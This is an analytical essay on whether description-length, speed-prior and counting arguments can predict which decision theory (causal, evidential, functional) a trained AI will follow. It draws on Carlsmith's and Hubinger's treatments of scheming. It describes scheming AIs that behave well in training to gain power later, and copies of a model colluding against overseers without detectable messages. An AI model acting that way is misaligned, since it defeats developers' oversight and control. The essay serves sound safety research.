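# Limits of Description-Length Arguments About Learned Decision Procedures

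## The argument from short programs to decision procedures

A decision procedure is the rule or computation a system uses to get from its beliefs and preferences to a choice. People use description-length arguments to predict which procedure an AI system will learn. They compare how many bits it takes to write down each candidate and conclude that training will probably produce the shortest. For instance, someone might argue that a trained AI will weigh only the effects of its actions, and ignore what those actions indicate about things it cannot affect, because a rule based only on effects is simpler. Similar arguments use running time or circuit size instead of length.

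Writers on AI risk have developed such arguments mostly about an AI's goals, usually when debating scheming, which means behaving well in training in order to gain power later for other ends. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives an example in which a developer trains a model to collect as many gold coins as it can within ten minutes. The goal of maximising gold coins over the next ten minutes would earn the same reward as the goal of maximising them over all time. If the goal without a time limit is in some sense simpler, and training selects for simplicity as well as reward, the model may end up with that goal, even though nothing that happens after the tenth minute affects its training. Carlsmith offers this as a supposition, not a finding. The same reasoning becomes an argument about decision procedures if the two goals are replaced with two ways of choosing.

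### One game, several ways of choosing

In a prisoner's dilemma two players each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the structure: whatever the other player does, each is better off defecting, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the twin prisoner's dilemma the other player is a copy of oneself. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a research note on an experiment with the language model Kimi K2.6, has a version with small numbers (the player's own points come first):

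| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | +1 / +1 | −1 / +2 |
| **Player defects** | +2 / −1 | 0 / 0 |

A player who cooperates in effect gives up one point so that the copy gets two. The copy has the same weights (the numbers that determine what a model computes) and reads the same prompt, but nothing the player does can affect the copy's choice.

A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. She cannot alter the copy's move, so she assigns a fixed probability p to the copy cooperating. Cooperating is then worth 2p − 1 and defecting is worth 2p. Defecting is better by one point whatever p is, so two CDT twins both defect and get nothing. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) applies this calculation to two identical deterministic programs and objects that it gives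 weight to logically impossible outcomes, since such programs cannot act differently. Many decision theorists still hold that defecting is rational.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news, counting what the act indicates about things it does not cause. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, EDT and causal decision theory both multiply the utility of each outcome by a probability and add up the products. EDT uses the probability of each state of the world given the act, while causal decision theory uses the unconditional probability of states that the act cannot influence. If the twin is certain to match the agent's choice, cooperating yields +1 and defecting yields 0, so an EDT agent cooperates.

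The certainty matters, because language models usually sample their answers and two copies can differ. If the twin's choice matches the player's with probability q, whichever choice that is, cooperating is worth 2q − 1 and defecting is worth 2 − 2q, so an EDT agent cooperates only if q is above three quarters. A footnote in the Kimi note considers what a model might believe about how often it cooperates. A model that knows its exact cooperation rate learns nothing about its copy's move from its own, and under EDT it should defect. With these payoffs, a model that thinks every cooperation rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely should also defect. A model that is sure it either always cooperates or always defects, but doesn't know which, should cooperate.

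Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose another route to cooperation. They compare an agent and a predictor's accurate model of that agent to two calculators. Both calculators will show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other, because they compute the same function. Twins also compute the same decision function. An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) asks which output of its decision function would turn out best, given that the output will be the same wherever that function runs. The agent gets +1 if the output is "cooperate" and 0 if it is "defect", so it cooperates.

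Updateless decision theory (UDT), an earlier proposal by Wei Dai, is closely related to FDT. A UDT agent chooses a policy, which is a plan for what to do on every possible observation, and keeps to it after seeing which observation comes. The twin game doesn't show this feature because there is nothing to observe before choosing, but a variant of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes does. One box holds a thousand dollars. A predictor that is right 99% of the time puts a million dollars in the other box only if it expects that the player, on seeing the million, will leave the thousand behind. CDT and EDT agents would take both boxes on seeing the million, so the predictor seldom puts it there. FDT and UDT agents leave the thousand and usually collect the million.

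MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the theories as expected utilities that differ by a few symbols:

- CDT: E[U | do(D = d), observations]
- EDT: E[U | D = d, observations]
- FDT: E[U | do(rule = r)]

Here D is the decision, and "do" means setting something from outside, cut off from its usual causes. In the FDT line, the agent sets its decision rule, and every copy of the rule changes along with it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody has a formal theory of how the copies depend on the rule, so an FDT agent could not yet find out what it needs to know, even in principle. They also separate FDT's updatelessness from the link between copies. Only the link matters in the twin game, where an updateless version of CDT still defects.

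Philosophers have disagreed for over fifty years about whether CDT or EDT is right. A forecast about trained networks doesn't need to settle this, because it is about which procedure a network will actually follow.

### Length, speed and size

The description length of something is the number of bits it takes to write it down in a chosen language. Kolmogorov complexity makes this exact by defining it as the length of the shortest program that produces a given output on a chosen universal machine, a computer that can imitate any other. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, since a one-line program prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. These lengths depend on the language or machine, which matters when two candidates have similar lengths.

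A trained network is not written as a program, so its description length needs interpretation. Carlsmith distinguishes two measures. The first is the length of the code if the network's algorithm were rewritten in a language such as Python, which is the notion the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger uses in his analysis of scheming. The second is the number of the network's own parameters that the algorithm occupies. Carlsmith leans towards the second, because parameters are a resource that training has to allocate and because counting them requires no arbitrary choice of programming language.

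A simplicity prior gives higher probability to programs or functions with shorter descriptions. The standard one, due to Ray Solomonoff, can be pictured as feeding a universal machine random coin flips as its program. The chance that the flips spell out a particular n-bit program is 2^−n, so each extra bit halves the program's weight. A 10-bit program gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program about one in a million. The probability of an output is the sum of the weights of all the programs that print it.

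A short program may take very long to run, so a speed prior penalises running time as well as length. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who introduced the idea, writes in *The New AI* that it is based on the fastest way of describing an object instead of the shortest. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) study a variant that weights each program by 2^−length divided by its running time. One extra bit therefore lowers the weight as much as doubling the running time does. They show that Schmidhuber's original prior counts length twice, so an extra bit lowers the weight as much as a fourfold increase in running time.

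The two kinds of prior can rank the same programs in opposite orders. For example, one program might be 10 bits long and need 2^20 steps, about a million, while another is 20 bits long and needs only 16. The simplicity prior gives the short program 1,024 times as much weight as the fast one, while the variant of Filan and colleagues gives the fast program 64 times as much weight as the short one. An argument from "simplicity" that does not specify its measure can therefore support either program. Both priors are also idealisations. No computer can calculate Solomonoff's, and the variant of Filan and colleagues is computable but not in polynomial time, so nobody uses them to train a network, and at best training behaves somewhat as if it used one of them.

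A minimal circuit is the circuit with the fewest gates that performs a task to a given standard. Suppose the task is to output "yes" when at least two of three inputs a, b and c are "yes". The obvious design, which checks each of the three pairs and combines the results, uses five gates. Four are enough: (a and b) or (c and (a or b)). These circuits have no loops. A program can repeat an instruction a million times by adding one line, but a circuit needs a million copies of the hardware, so the number of gates behaves more like running time than program length.

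### What gradient descent does

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. Large models have billions or more. Training starts with random parameter values. The training software runs the network on a batch of examples and scores its errors as a single number, the loss. It then uses calculus to work out, for every parameter at once, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the process with the next batch. This method is called gradient descent, or stochastic gradient descent (SGD) when the batches are drawn at random, as they usually are. In reinforcement learning, the network produces attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and similar updates make high-scoring attempts more likely.

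Nothing in this loop lists candidate decision procedures and counts their bits. If training favours short solutions, it must do so indirectly, through its inductive bias, which is whatever makes it favour one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. Carlsmith finds it most convincing that this happens because an algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more of them free for other work that earns reward. He also takes seriously the possibility that random initial parameters tend to produce simple functions before any reward is given.

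The need to limit computation can favour a longer program over a shorter one. A search through possible plans, for example, may take little code but many steps. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* suggests that a bias towards simplicity could be decisive in places like randomised mazes, where there are no shortcuts to learn and searching therefore takes little or no extra computation. Where shortcuts exist, a network might do better with a collection of them, which would be longer but faster.

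### The argument, step by step

With these pieces the argument runs as follows:

1. Several decision procedures would fit the training data equally well.
2. One of them has a shorter description than the others, or runs faster, or needs a smaller circuit.
3. Among solutions that fit equally well, training favours the short ones (or the fast ones).
4. So training will probably produce a network that uses the procedure named in step 2.

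Step 1 is plausible for most ordinary tasks. As Yudkowsky and Soares note, CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend the same action when events correlate with the agent's action only because the action causes them. A network that learns to fix software or book flights on its own may never encounter a case where the theories recommend different actions.

Step 3 makes a substantive claim only if "short" means something other than "likely". Carlsmith warns against a trivial sense of simplicity, in which "simpler" just means "has a higher prior probability". "The murderer is a man" is simpler in that sense than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", but only because it covers more suspects. Someone who calls causal reasoning simple because they expect training to produce it has assumed the conclusion. Length has to be defined first, and whether training favors short procedures has to be a separate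 claim that could turn out false.

Steps 2 and 4 also rest on an unstated premise, that the network has a single decision procedure. Hubinger's analysis of scheming explicitly makes the corresponding assumption about goals. As Carlsmith recounts it, every candidate model has the same world model and the same optimisation procedure, the complexities of the parts add up, and the candidates differ only in a "goal slot", a separate part that holds the goal. Carlsmith doubts that real models divide so neatly, since a schemer may need extra machinery for reasoning about when to defect. The argument about decision procedures would require a comparable slot for the rule of choice, but a network might instead have many contextual heuristics, learned responses that each have their own trigger, with no common rule behind them.

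### Why the answer matters

Unlike people, AI systems may routinely interact with exact copies of themselves, because anyone who has a model's weights can run many copies of it or inspect it to predict what it will do. MacDermott and colleagues describe a consequence for safety. Several proposals for controlling powerful AI have multiple systems police one another, in the hope that mutual defection will keep them honest. CDT agents might defect as hoped, but agents that cooperate with their twins could collude against their overseers without sending messages that the overseers could intercept.

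Chan (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings*, uses "acausal" for interactions like this, in which agents influence each other without communication or any other causal action. A reply to Chan's research note adds that a disposition to cooperate is not enough for different models to collude at a distance. They would also need further, possibly quite advanced, capabilities.

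CDT is not necessarily the safe outcome. The Kimi note says that scheming AIs might find some takeover strategies harder if they followed CDT, but adds that CDT agents may be more prone to turf wars with one another, which could destabilise a company's internal security. They would also miss forms of cooperation that may be crucial for avoiding the worst futures. Developers who want either disposition have reason to ask which one training tends to produce by default.

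It makes sense to test step 2 first, since the argument cannot start unless one procedure is shorter by enough to matter. The move from lengths, or from numbers of possible models, to probabilities comes next. This includes the counting arguments that *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* criticizes. Step 3 is a claim about real networks, so it calls for evidence on length first, then on speed and circuit size. Step 1 raises a difficulty for observers, who may be unable to tell from behaviour which of several procedures produced it, and it fails altogether if the training signal itself rewards one kind of choice over another. The premise of a single procedure comes last, because the other steps are hard to state without provisionally assuming it.

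## Which decision procedure has the shorter description, and by how much

One could check whether CDT is simpler than EDT by writing out both rules and counting the symbols. The count depends on the language and on what is assumed as given. The difference may be only a few dozen bits, which is negligible or decisive depending on how training uses description length.

### Three meanings of "simple"

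Carlsmith calls his two measures *re-writing simplicity* (the length of the code) and *parameter simplicity* (the number of parameters the algorithm takes up). He distinguishes both from *trivial simplicity*, where "simple" just means "probable".

Re-writing simplicity depends on the level of abstraction as well as the choice of language. A literal transcription of a network into Python would contain every parameter and be as long as the network. The measure is informative only if the network implements some more abstract function that a programmer could state without copying the weights. Carlsmith thinks people who argue from simplicity generally assume this, and he leaves open how well their arguments would work without it. Likewise, a ten-line program for CDT describes how a network chooses only if the network's choices come from something with the same structure as the program.

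Nobody has settled how to measure parameter simplicity. The same parameters may serve several purposes at once, so it can be unclear how many of them belong to the decision procedure. Carlsmith admits that this notion is hazier than the length of rewritten code, and observes that Hubinger sometimes seems to have it in mind without clearly separating the two.

Trivial simplicity is easily confused with description length because both are measured in bits. If half the suspects in a murder case are men, it takes one bit of evidence to establish that the murderer is a man. That bit measures how much the hypothesis narrows the possibilities. Similarly, "training will produce a CDT agent" could be a one-bit hypothesis even if implementing CDT took ten thousand lines of code.

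Some people hope that the choice of simplicity measure won't matter, because every reasonable measure tracks one objective property. Carlsmith calls this view "simplicity realism". He grants that different measures often agree, but doesn't assume that they must.

### The constant in the invariance theorem

A mathematical result seems to support the realist. The invariance theorem concerns any two universal machines U and V. Write K_U(x) for the length of the shortest program that prints the string x on U, and K_V(x) for the same length on V. There is a constant c, which depends on the machines but not on x, such that for every x

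|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter, a program for U that reads and runs programs written for V. Putting this interpreter before a V program makes it run on U, so the shortest U program for x is longer than the shortest V program for x by at most the interpreter's length. The same argument works with U and V swapped.

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) notes that description lengths in LISP and Python may differ by up to a large constant, but that this constant is irrelevant for long enough strings. If the interpreter takes a thousand bits, switching languages changes the complexity of a billion-bit string by at most a thousand bits, or one millionth of the string's length.

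Decision rules are short, however. The constant in the invariance theorem can be arbitrarily large, as *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) points out, so it can greatly affect the complexity of short strings. Comparing two candidates is even less reliable than measuring one, because a change of machine might lengthen one description by c bits and shorten the other by c bits, moving the gap by 2c. If c is 200, the theorem does not rule out a change of machine reversing any lead smaller than 400 bits.

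*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) shows how to reverse any ranking of two strings by complexity. If the first string has a shorter program than the second on some machine, one can build a new machine that behaves the same way, except that a certain very short program makes it run the old machine's program for the second string. The second string is then simpler than the first on the new machine. *LT^2C^2* (2013) notes that, in the extreme case, any given sequence has minimal complexity on some machine.

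A realist can reply that nobody would choose such a rigged machine. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes a remark in which Kolmogorov expected description lengths on "reasonable" machines to differ by at most hundreds of bits, rather than tens of thousands. That difference is small for a book or a genome, but it may exceed the entire length of a one-line decision rule, so the agreement doesn't help when comparing rules that short.

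Comparing the two lengths is also hard in practice, because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity. People can only write a program for each procedure and measure its length, which gives an upper limit on the length of the procedure's shortest description. A shorter program might exist for either one, so even if the program someone writes for CDT is shorter than the one for EDT, EDT might have the shorter description.

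### The same rules in two languages

The order can change even without a rigged machine. Two small languages show this, one suited to statistics and the other to the study of causes. Both have `sum` and `argmax`, which finds the option that makes the next expression largest. `U` is utility, `act` is the agent's action, `rule` is its whole policy, `seen` is what it has observed, and `state` is everything relevant that the act cannot affect. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, `state` is the disposition that the copies share, and we assume for simplicity that it determines what the other copy does.

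The statistical language's primitive is a joint probability distribution, a table that gives a probability to every combination of values of the variables. The programmer can ask for the probability of one thing given another, `P(x | y)`, or for expected utility given some facts, `E(U | y)`.

```
EDT:     argmax a: E(U | act=a)

Policy:  (argmax r: E(U | rule=r))(seen)

CDT:     argmax a: sum s: P(state=s) * E(U | state=s, act=a)
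```

The EDT program picks the act with the highest expected utility conditional on that act. The CDT program has to keep the act from counting as evidence about the state, so it goes through the possible states one at a time and weights each by its unconditional probability. The policy program picks the rule with the highest expected utility conditional on that rule, then applies it to what the agent has observed. The EDT and CDT programs leave out observations because the twin game has none.

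The primitive of the causal language is a causal graph. Its arrows run from causes to effects, and it stores the probability of each variable given its direct causes. In this language, `E` gives expected utility after an intervention, and `:=` means that something outside the system sets the variable, which cuts the arrows leading into it.

```
CDT:     argmax a: E(U; act:=a)

Policy:  (argmax r: E(U; rule:=r))(seen)

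EDT:     argmax a:
           (sum s: P(state=s) * P(act=a | state=s) * E(U; state:=s, act:=a))
           / (sum s: P(state=s) * P(act=a | state=s))
```

CDT now has the shorter description. An intervention removes the information about what the act indicates about the state, so the EDT program has to reconstruct it using Bayes' rule.

The two versions of each theory give the same answers. Suppose the shared disposition is equally likely to be cooperative or uncooperative, and the agent's act matches it 90% of the time. With the payoffs in the Kimi note, both CDT programs compute an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Both EDT programs compute 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 for cooperating and 0.2 for defecting.

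A description's length is the number of names in it, counting repeats and ignoring punctuation. Each language uses twelve different names, so four bits are enough to specify one.

| | Statistical language | Causal language |
|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | 6 names, 24 bits | 28 names, 112 bits |
| **Policy selection** | 7 names, 28 bits | 7 names, 28 bits |
| **CDT** | 13 names, 52 bits | 6 names, 24 bits |

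In the statistical language, EDT is 28 bits shorter than CDT, and a literal simplicity prior over these programs would favour it by about 268 million to one. In the causal language, CDT is 88 bits shorter, and the same kind of prior would favour it by about 3 × 10^26 to one. Two people using the same method with different languages could therefore reach opposite conclusions and each be nearly certain. Changing the language shifts the gap by 116 bits, which is well within the disagreement that Kolmogorov expected between reasonable machines. A better programmer could shorten the long EDT program, for instance by naming the repeated product once, but it would be hard to make it shorter than a six-name program.

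Another notation makes the theories equally long. Yudkowsky and Soares write EDT, CDT and FDT as a single formula, which adds up the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability in the hypothetical scenario where the agent takes the act. The theories differ only in how they construct that scenario. A language with "hypothetical scenario" as a primitive would put those differences in its definitions, so all three theories would have the same length.

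### What the world model already contains

Someone might object that the statistical language is more basic, so description lengths in that language should count for more. EDT does need less information than CDT. According to MacDermott and colleagues, an agent could get everything EDT requires by watching similar agents face the same decision and recording their acts and the outcomes. CDT requires the results of interventions. To get those by observation, someone would have to assign acts to the agents at random, in a way that no predictor could have foreseen.

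A joint distribution doesn't settle which variables are causes and which are effects. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that the "do" operation is defined only once someone has specified a causal graph. In the 13-name CDT program, `state` stands for the variables that the act cannot affect. Someone has to list those variables for the program, and the count above didn't include that list.

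The argument that EDT is simpler is good for a system that starts with only correlations, but weaker for a network that has to act. To fix software or run a business, a network must predict the effects of its interventions, so it will probably represent causes whatever its decision procedure is. If its world model already contains a causal graph, CDT can use that graph without adding it to the description. EDT doesn't need to add its conditional probabilities either, because they can be computed from the joint distribution, which is the product of the probabilities stored in the graph. The two procedures then differ only in whether they compute interventional or conditional probabilities from the same model.

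A causal world model may lack the probabilities of the agent's own decisions, which EDT needs. MacDermott and colleagues mention influence diagrams, a common way of drawing decision problems that leaves these probabilities blank. If a network's world model had the same gap, the term `P(act=a | state=s)` would be missing, and only EDT would require the network to learn to predict its own decisions. Language models see a great deal of text about language models and may well have learned to do this, but whether a particular network has done so can't be determined from the general form of the two theories.

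### Theories without a single agreed form

The short programs also treat each theory as a finished rule, though none is quite finished. CDT weights outcomes with a causal probability function, which can differ from the probabilities the agent uses to update its beliefs. Causal decision theorists haven't agreed on how to define this function. Everitt and colleagues cite four formulations of CDT and adopt Brian Skyrms's, which they combine with Judea Pearl's calculus of interventions. The six-name program is short because Pearl's calculus is built into its language. A program for another formulation would have a different length and might choose differently in some cases.

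Everitt and colleagues show that EDT has two versions when an agent must make several decisions in a row, so it looks better defined only for single decisions. An action-evidential agent treats only its next act as evidence, while a policy-evidential agent also treats as evidence what it would do later, including in situations that may never arise.

In one example, a parasite makes people want to pet cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant but is evidence of infection, so both kinds of EDT agent refuse to do it. Before any kitten appears, the agent can pay to see a doctor, who tests for the parasite and removes it. The policy-evidential agent reflects that it would not pet a kitten if it met one, takes this as a sign of health, and skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent doesn't have this evidence yet and prefers to go. In the numerical version, seeing the doctor lowers utility by 4 units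 and untreated infection lowers it by 10, so an agent that won't pet kittens should go if it puts the chance of infection above 40%. The action-evidential agent's estimate can be above 40% while the policy-evidential agent's is below it.

CDT does not split into separate act and policy versions. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the next act and intervening on the whole future policy give the same prediction of the agent's next observation. A causal intervention provides no evidence about the hidden state, so intervening on later acts as well doesn't change the prediction.

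EDT splits into two versions, and specifying one of them takes one more bit. That bit counts against a prediction that training will produce one particular version, but not against a prediction that it will produce some form of EDT. Two programs of length L + 1 have a combined weight of 2 × 2^−(L+1), which equals the weight of a single program of length L.

FDT's description length is even harder to measure. An FDT agent must consider what would happen if its decision function gave an output that it mathematically cannot give. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that when mathematicians assume something false in order to refute it, such as that there is a largest prime, anything follows from the assumption. If FDT's suppositions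 worked this way, two-boxing in Newcomb's problem would imply both that the second box was empty and that it held a million dollars. Schwarz also asks whether an agent that supposes FDT gives a different answer to one problem may assume that FDT's answers to other problems stay the same.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. They say that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction, and that people cope fairly well with being predicted. They may be right that workable heuristics exist. But until someone writes one down, there is no FDT program to compare in length with CDT's.

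The difficulty of formalising FDT doesn't show that training is unlikely to produce FDT-like behaviour, because a short program can imitate a procedure that is hard to formalise. The seven-name policy program in the statistical language leaves the thousand dollars behind in the transparent-box problem and cooperates with its twin, as FDT does, without having to suppose anything impossible. MacDermott and colleagues call this theory updateless EDT. They think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because the two seem to diverge only on problems that philosophers doubt are well defined.

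### Hubinger's sum

In the debate over scheming, the best-known comparison of lengths avoids these problems by holding the decision procedure fixed. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, pictures a trained model as three parts and adds up their lengths:

length of model = world model + optimisation procedure + goal

The optimisation procedure is whatever the model uses to find ways to achieve its goal, given its understanding of the world. Hubinger doesn't expect real models to divide up like this, but thinks the conclusions will generalise. He varies only the goal because every candidate must understand the world and be able to do many kinds of tasks.

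Hubinger then compares models that all behave perfectly in training. One wants what the training process rewards, so its goal has to contain the full training objective. Another wants to find out what its trainers are after and do it, so it needs a reliable way of identifying that. A schemer can want anything in the long term, such as gold coins. It works out while running that it should please its trainers for now, which takes extra computation but, on Hubinger's account, no extra description. As the training objective gets more complicated, the goals of the first two models get longer, while the schemer's doesn't. Hubinger concludes that simplicity favours the schemer if the objective is complicated enough.

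Hubinger's reasoning doesn't support an argument that training will produce CDT, because such an argument varies the middle term, which he holds constant. The scheming argument also relies on the enormous number of goals a schemer could have, which makes the shortest of them likely to be very short. CDT and EDT are each a single rule or a small family of rules, and neither has a large pool of short variants.

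The sum also becomes less reliable when the procedure varies, because its terms are no longer independent. A procedure's length depends on what it can use from the world model. In the causal language, the same policy program can even be two different decision procedures, depending on the world model's graph. When the graph represents physical causes, setting the agent's rule doesn't change its twin's rule, and the program is an updateless version of CDT that defects. MacDermott and colleagues apply the same formula to a graph of logical dependence, where setting the agent's rule also changes the twin's rule. The program is then FDT and cooperates. The two agents run identical code and only their world models differ, so holding the world model fixed while comparing these procedures already decides between them.

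Hubinger doesn't estimate the size of the schemer's advantage, though he stresses that it matters a lot. If honest models take 10 more bits to describe than schemers, developers might make up the difference with fairly modest changes to training, but a 10,000-bit difference might require them to rebuild the training process.

### How small the difference could be

Carlsmith tries to put an upper limit on how much capacity a schemer could save by not storing "honesty" as its goal. He assumes a model with a trillion parameters, at most 1% of which represent concepts as complex as honesty. If the model knows at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes up at most about a million parameters. The schemer would therefore save at most about a millionth of the model's capacity. He considers the estimate quite conservative.

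The schemer would save even less than that, because it has to understand honesty to fake it. Once the concept is in the world model, the relevant quantity is the extra description length needed to use it as a goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but it isn't clear that someone who has learned both needs more brain capacity to pursue one than the other.

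Carlsmith bounds the number of bits needed to point to a concept. Suppose the model has 2^50 concepts, about a million billion, that could serve as goals. Labels of 50 bits are enough to tell them apart, so efficient labels average at most 50 bits. If the honest model's goal has a label of average length, and each bit takes one parameter, a schemer saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. He offers this as an aid to intuition and expects a detailed version to be tricky.

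The same reasoning gives an even smaller number for decision procedures. A language model trained on philosophy and economics already represents CDT and EDT. If it knew a thousand decision procedures, labels of at most 10 bits would be enough to identify each one, and any two labels would differ in length by less than 10 bits. This leaves out the information needed to connect a procedure to the model's choices. A model can explain a theory without following it, and nobody knows how many more parameters it takes to follow it.

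### Saved capacity or prior probability

Whether 50 bits is a lot depends on how the saving helps in training. If short algorithms do well because they leave parameters free, as Carlsmith finds most plausible, saving 50 bits would help a trillion-parameter model only as much as adding 50 parameters. Such a small gain seems unlikely to affect the outcome of training.

If training instead behaves like a draw from a literal simplicity prior, each bit doubles the odds, so a 50-bit advantage means odds of 2^50, or about 10^15 to one. Carlsmith reads Hubinger as assuming roughly this, that training selects a model with probability proportional to its simplicity, but doesn't take the assumption for granted himself. The same 50 bits are negligible under the other account and nearly conclusive under this one, so the length of each procedure can't settle the matter without an account of how strongly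 training favors simplicity. Experiments on trained networks are needed to tell which account is closer to the truth.

On the literal reading, training will find the shortest decision rule that fits the data. Carlsmith is sceptical of similar predictions about goals. He points out that if training selected very hard for simple goals, a model trained to collect gold coins should end up with the simplest possible long-term goal, which might be maximising hydrogen, even if hydrogen never came up in training. CDT and EDT are well known because philosophers found them worth defending, which is no reason to expect either to be the shortest rule. An unnamed rule that agrees with both on ordinary tasks but behaves oddly in cases involving copies of the agent could be shorter than either.

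One explanation for a bias towards simplicity is that patterns in the real world tend to be simple, so a learner that prefers simple patterns predicts well. Carlsmith questions whether this explanation extends easily to goals, since there is no true goal for a model to discover unless some form of moral realism is true. The explanation also doesn't extend easily to decision procedures that recommend the same act in every training example, since the data contain no pattern that one of them captures better than another.

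### How much data cancels a shorter description

Even under a literal simplicity prior, training data can overturn the advantage of a shorter description. If training behaves like Bayesian updating, we can calculate how much data that takes. A procedure whose description is b bits shorter starts with odds of 2^b to 1 in its favor. Each training example multiplies those odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two procedures give to the correct output. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and one bit equals ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

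Suppose that CDT is 10 bits shorter than a rival, so that it starts with odds of 1,024 to one, or 6.93 nats. Suppose also that each relevant example favours the rival by 0.01 nats, which means that the rival gives the correct output a probability about 1% higher. After 6.93 / 0.01 = 693 such examples the odds are even, and any further examples put the rival ahead. The number grows only in proportion to the lead:

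| Lead in description length | Examples needed to cancel it |
|---|---|
| 10 bits | 693 |
| 28 bits (EDT's lead in the statistical language) | 1,941 |
| 50 bits | 3,466 |
| 88 bits (CDT's lead in the causal language) | 6,100 |
| 10,000 bits | 693,147 |

These numbers are small next to the training data of a large language model, which run to trillions of words. A few thousand passages in which people reason about Newcomb's problem, or a few thousand rewarded games against copies, could cancel any lead in the table except the last. Over a billion examples, a 10-bit lead would be cancelled if the data favoured the longer procedure by an average of seven billionths of a nat per example. The shorter description therefore decides the outcome only if the procedures fit the data almost exactly equally well across the whole of training. If no example favours either procedure, the lead survives however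 small it is.

If a shorter description helps only by saving capacity, the shorter procedure's advantage is much easier to overturn. Suppose that doubling a model's size would improve its predictions by 0.05 nats per example. Freeing 50 parameters in a trillion-parameter model would then improve them by about 4 × 10^−12 nats per example. A 0.01-nat advantage for the rival on one example in a billion would outweigh that.

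## Counting arguments and what remains of them

Some predictions about training are based on the number of possible models with a property instead of on description lengths. The premise of such a counting argument is that more possible models have property X, and the conclusion is that training will probably produce X. The best-developed example concerns scheming, and most of the objections to it also apply to counting arguments about decision procedures.

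### Carlsmith's two arguments

Carlsmith sorts the models that would earn high reward by their goals. In the gold-coin example, one kind aims only to collect coins within an episode, the period over which training scores it. A second aims for something that nearly always accompanies this, such as getting round gold things when coins are the only ones around, and a third aims for the reward itself. All of these goals are fairly specific, whereas a schemer, as in Hubinger's comparison, can have almost any long-term goal. So there are more high-reward schemers than high-reward non-schemers and, other things equal, training should produce a schemer. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument. It depends on scheming being a good strategy for those long-term goals, which he considers uncertain.

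Training selects for some goals over others, so it can produce goals that are good for people even if few possible goals are. Similarly, almost no arrangement of car parts is a car, yet factories build cars. This selection is missing from a cruder argument, which is that training will probably miss good goals because they are rare. The strict argument is that too many schemers remain even after selection by reward.

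Carlsmith doesn't accept the last step. That step would follow if training were equally likely to pick any of the high-reward models, but training may favour a whole class of them. He compares this to guessing where Bob ate. Bob's area may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if Bob prefers Mexican food, he may eat at a Mexican restaurant anyway. Someone who doesn't know Bob's tastes might spread their probability over cuisines instead of restaurants. The number of restaurants still has some relevance, since it affects how good the best one in each cuisine is likely to be.

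Modest selection can overcome an enormous count. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, a ratio Carlsmith made up for illustration, and each step of gradient descent at least halves the remaining goals. Then 100 steps are enough to cancel the ratio, and a very large training run may have more than a million. However many steps there are, selection for reward can separate schemers from other models only if something about scheming lowers reward, such as the extra reasoning it takes.

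Carlsmith does give weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer and still get high reward, so without some further reason why training would avoid schemers, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He would not give the same weight to the idea that a model behaves well because it wants its developers to get raises, since hardly any goals would lead a model to do that. He admits that the argument is informal and unprincipled, and worries that he finds it convincing partly because the people around him take scheming seriously. He still concludes in *Scheming AIs* that some version of it underlies most other arguments for expecting schemers. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for models that have goals and understand their situation.

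### The parallel with overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope build an argument of the same form whose conclusion is known to be false. A network overfits when it matches its training examples but does badly on new ones. To generalise, a network has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas an overfitting network can do almost anything on examples it hasn't seen. So there are "more" overfitting networks, and by this reasoning training should produce one.

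Belrose and Pope use an example from Caballero and colleagues (2022), a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million problems and 19,999 possible sums, which makes 19,999^100,000,000 possible mappings from problems to answers. That number has about 430 million digits. The training set had only 992 problems, and fixing their answers leaves 19,999^99,999,008 mappings, which still has about 430 million digits. A mapping drawn at random from these has one chance in 19,999 of getting any given new problem right. Belrose and Pope found that standard software could not compute the share of mappings that get more than half the new problems right. Using logarithms gives roughly one in 10^185,000,000. Yet networks trained on this task generalise to new problems.

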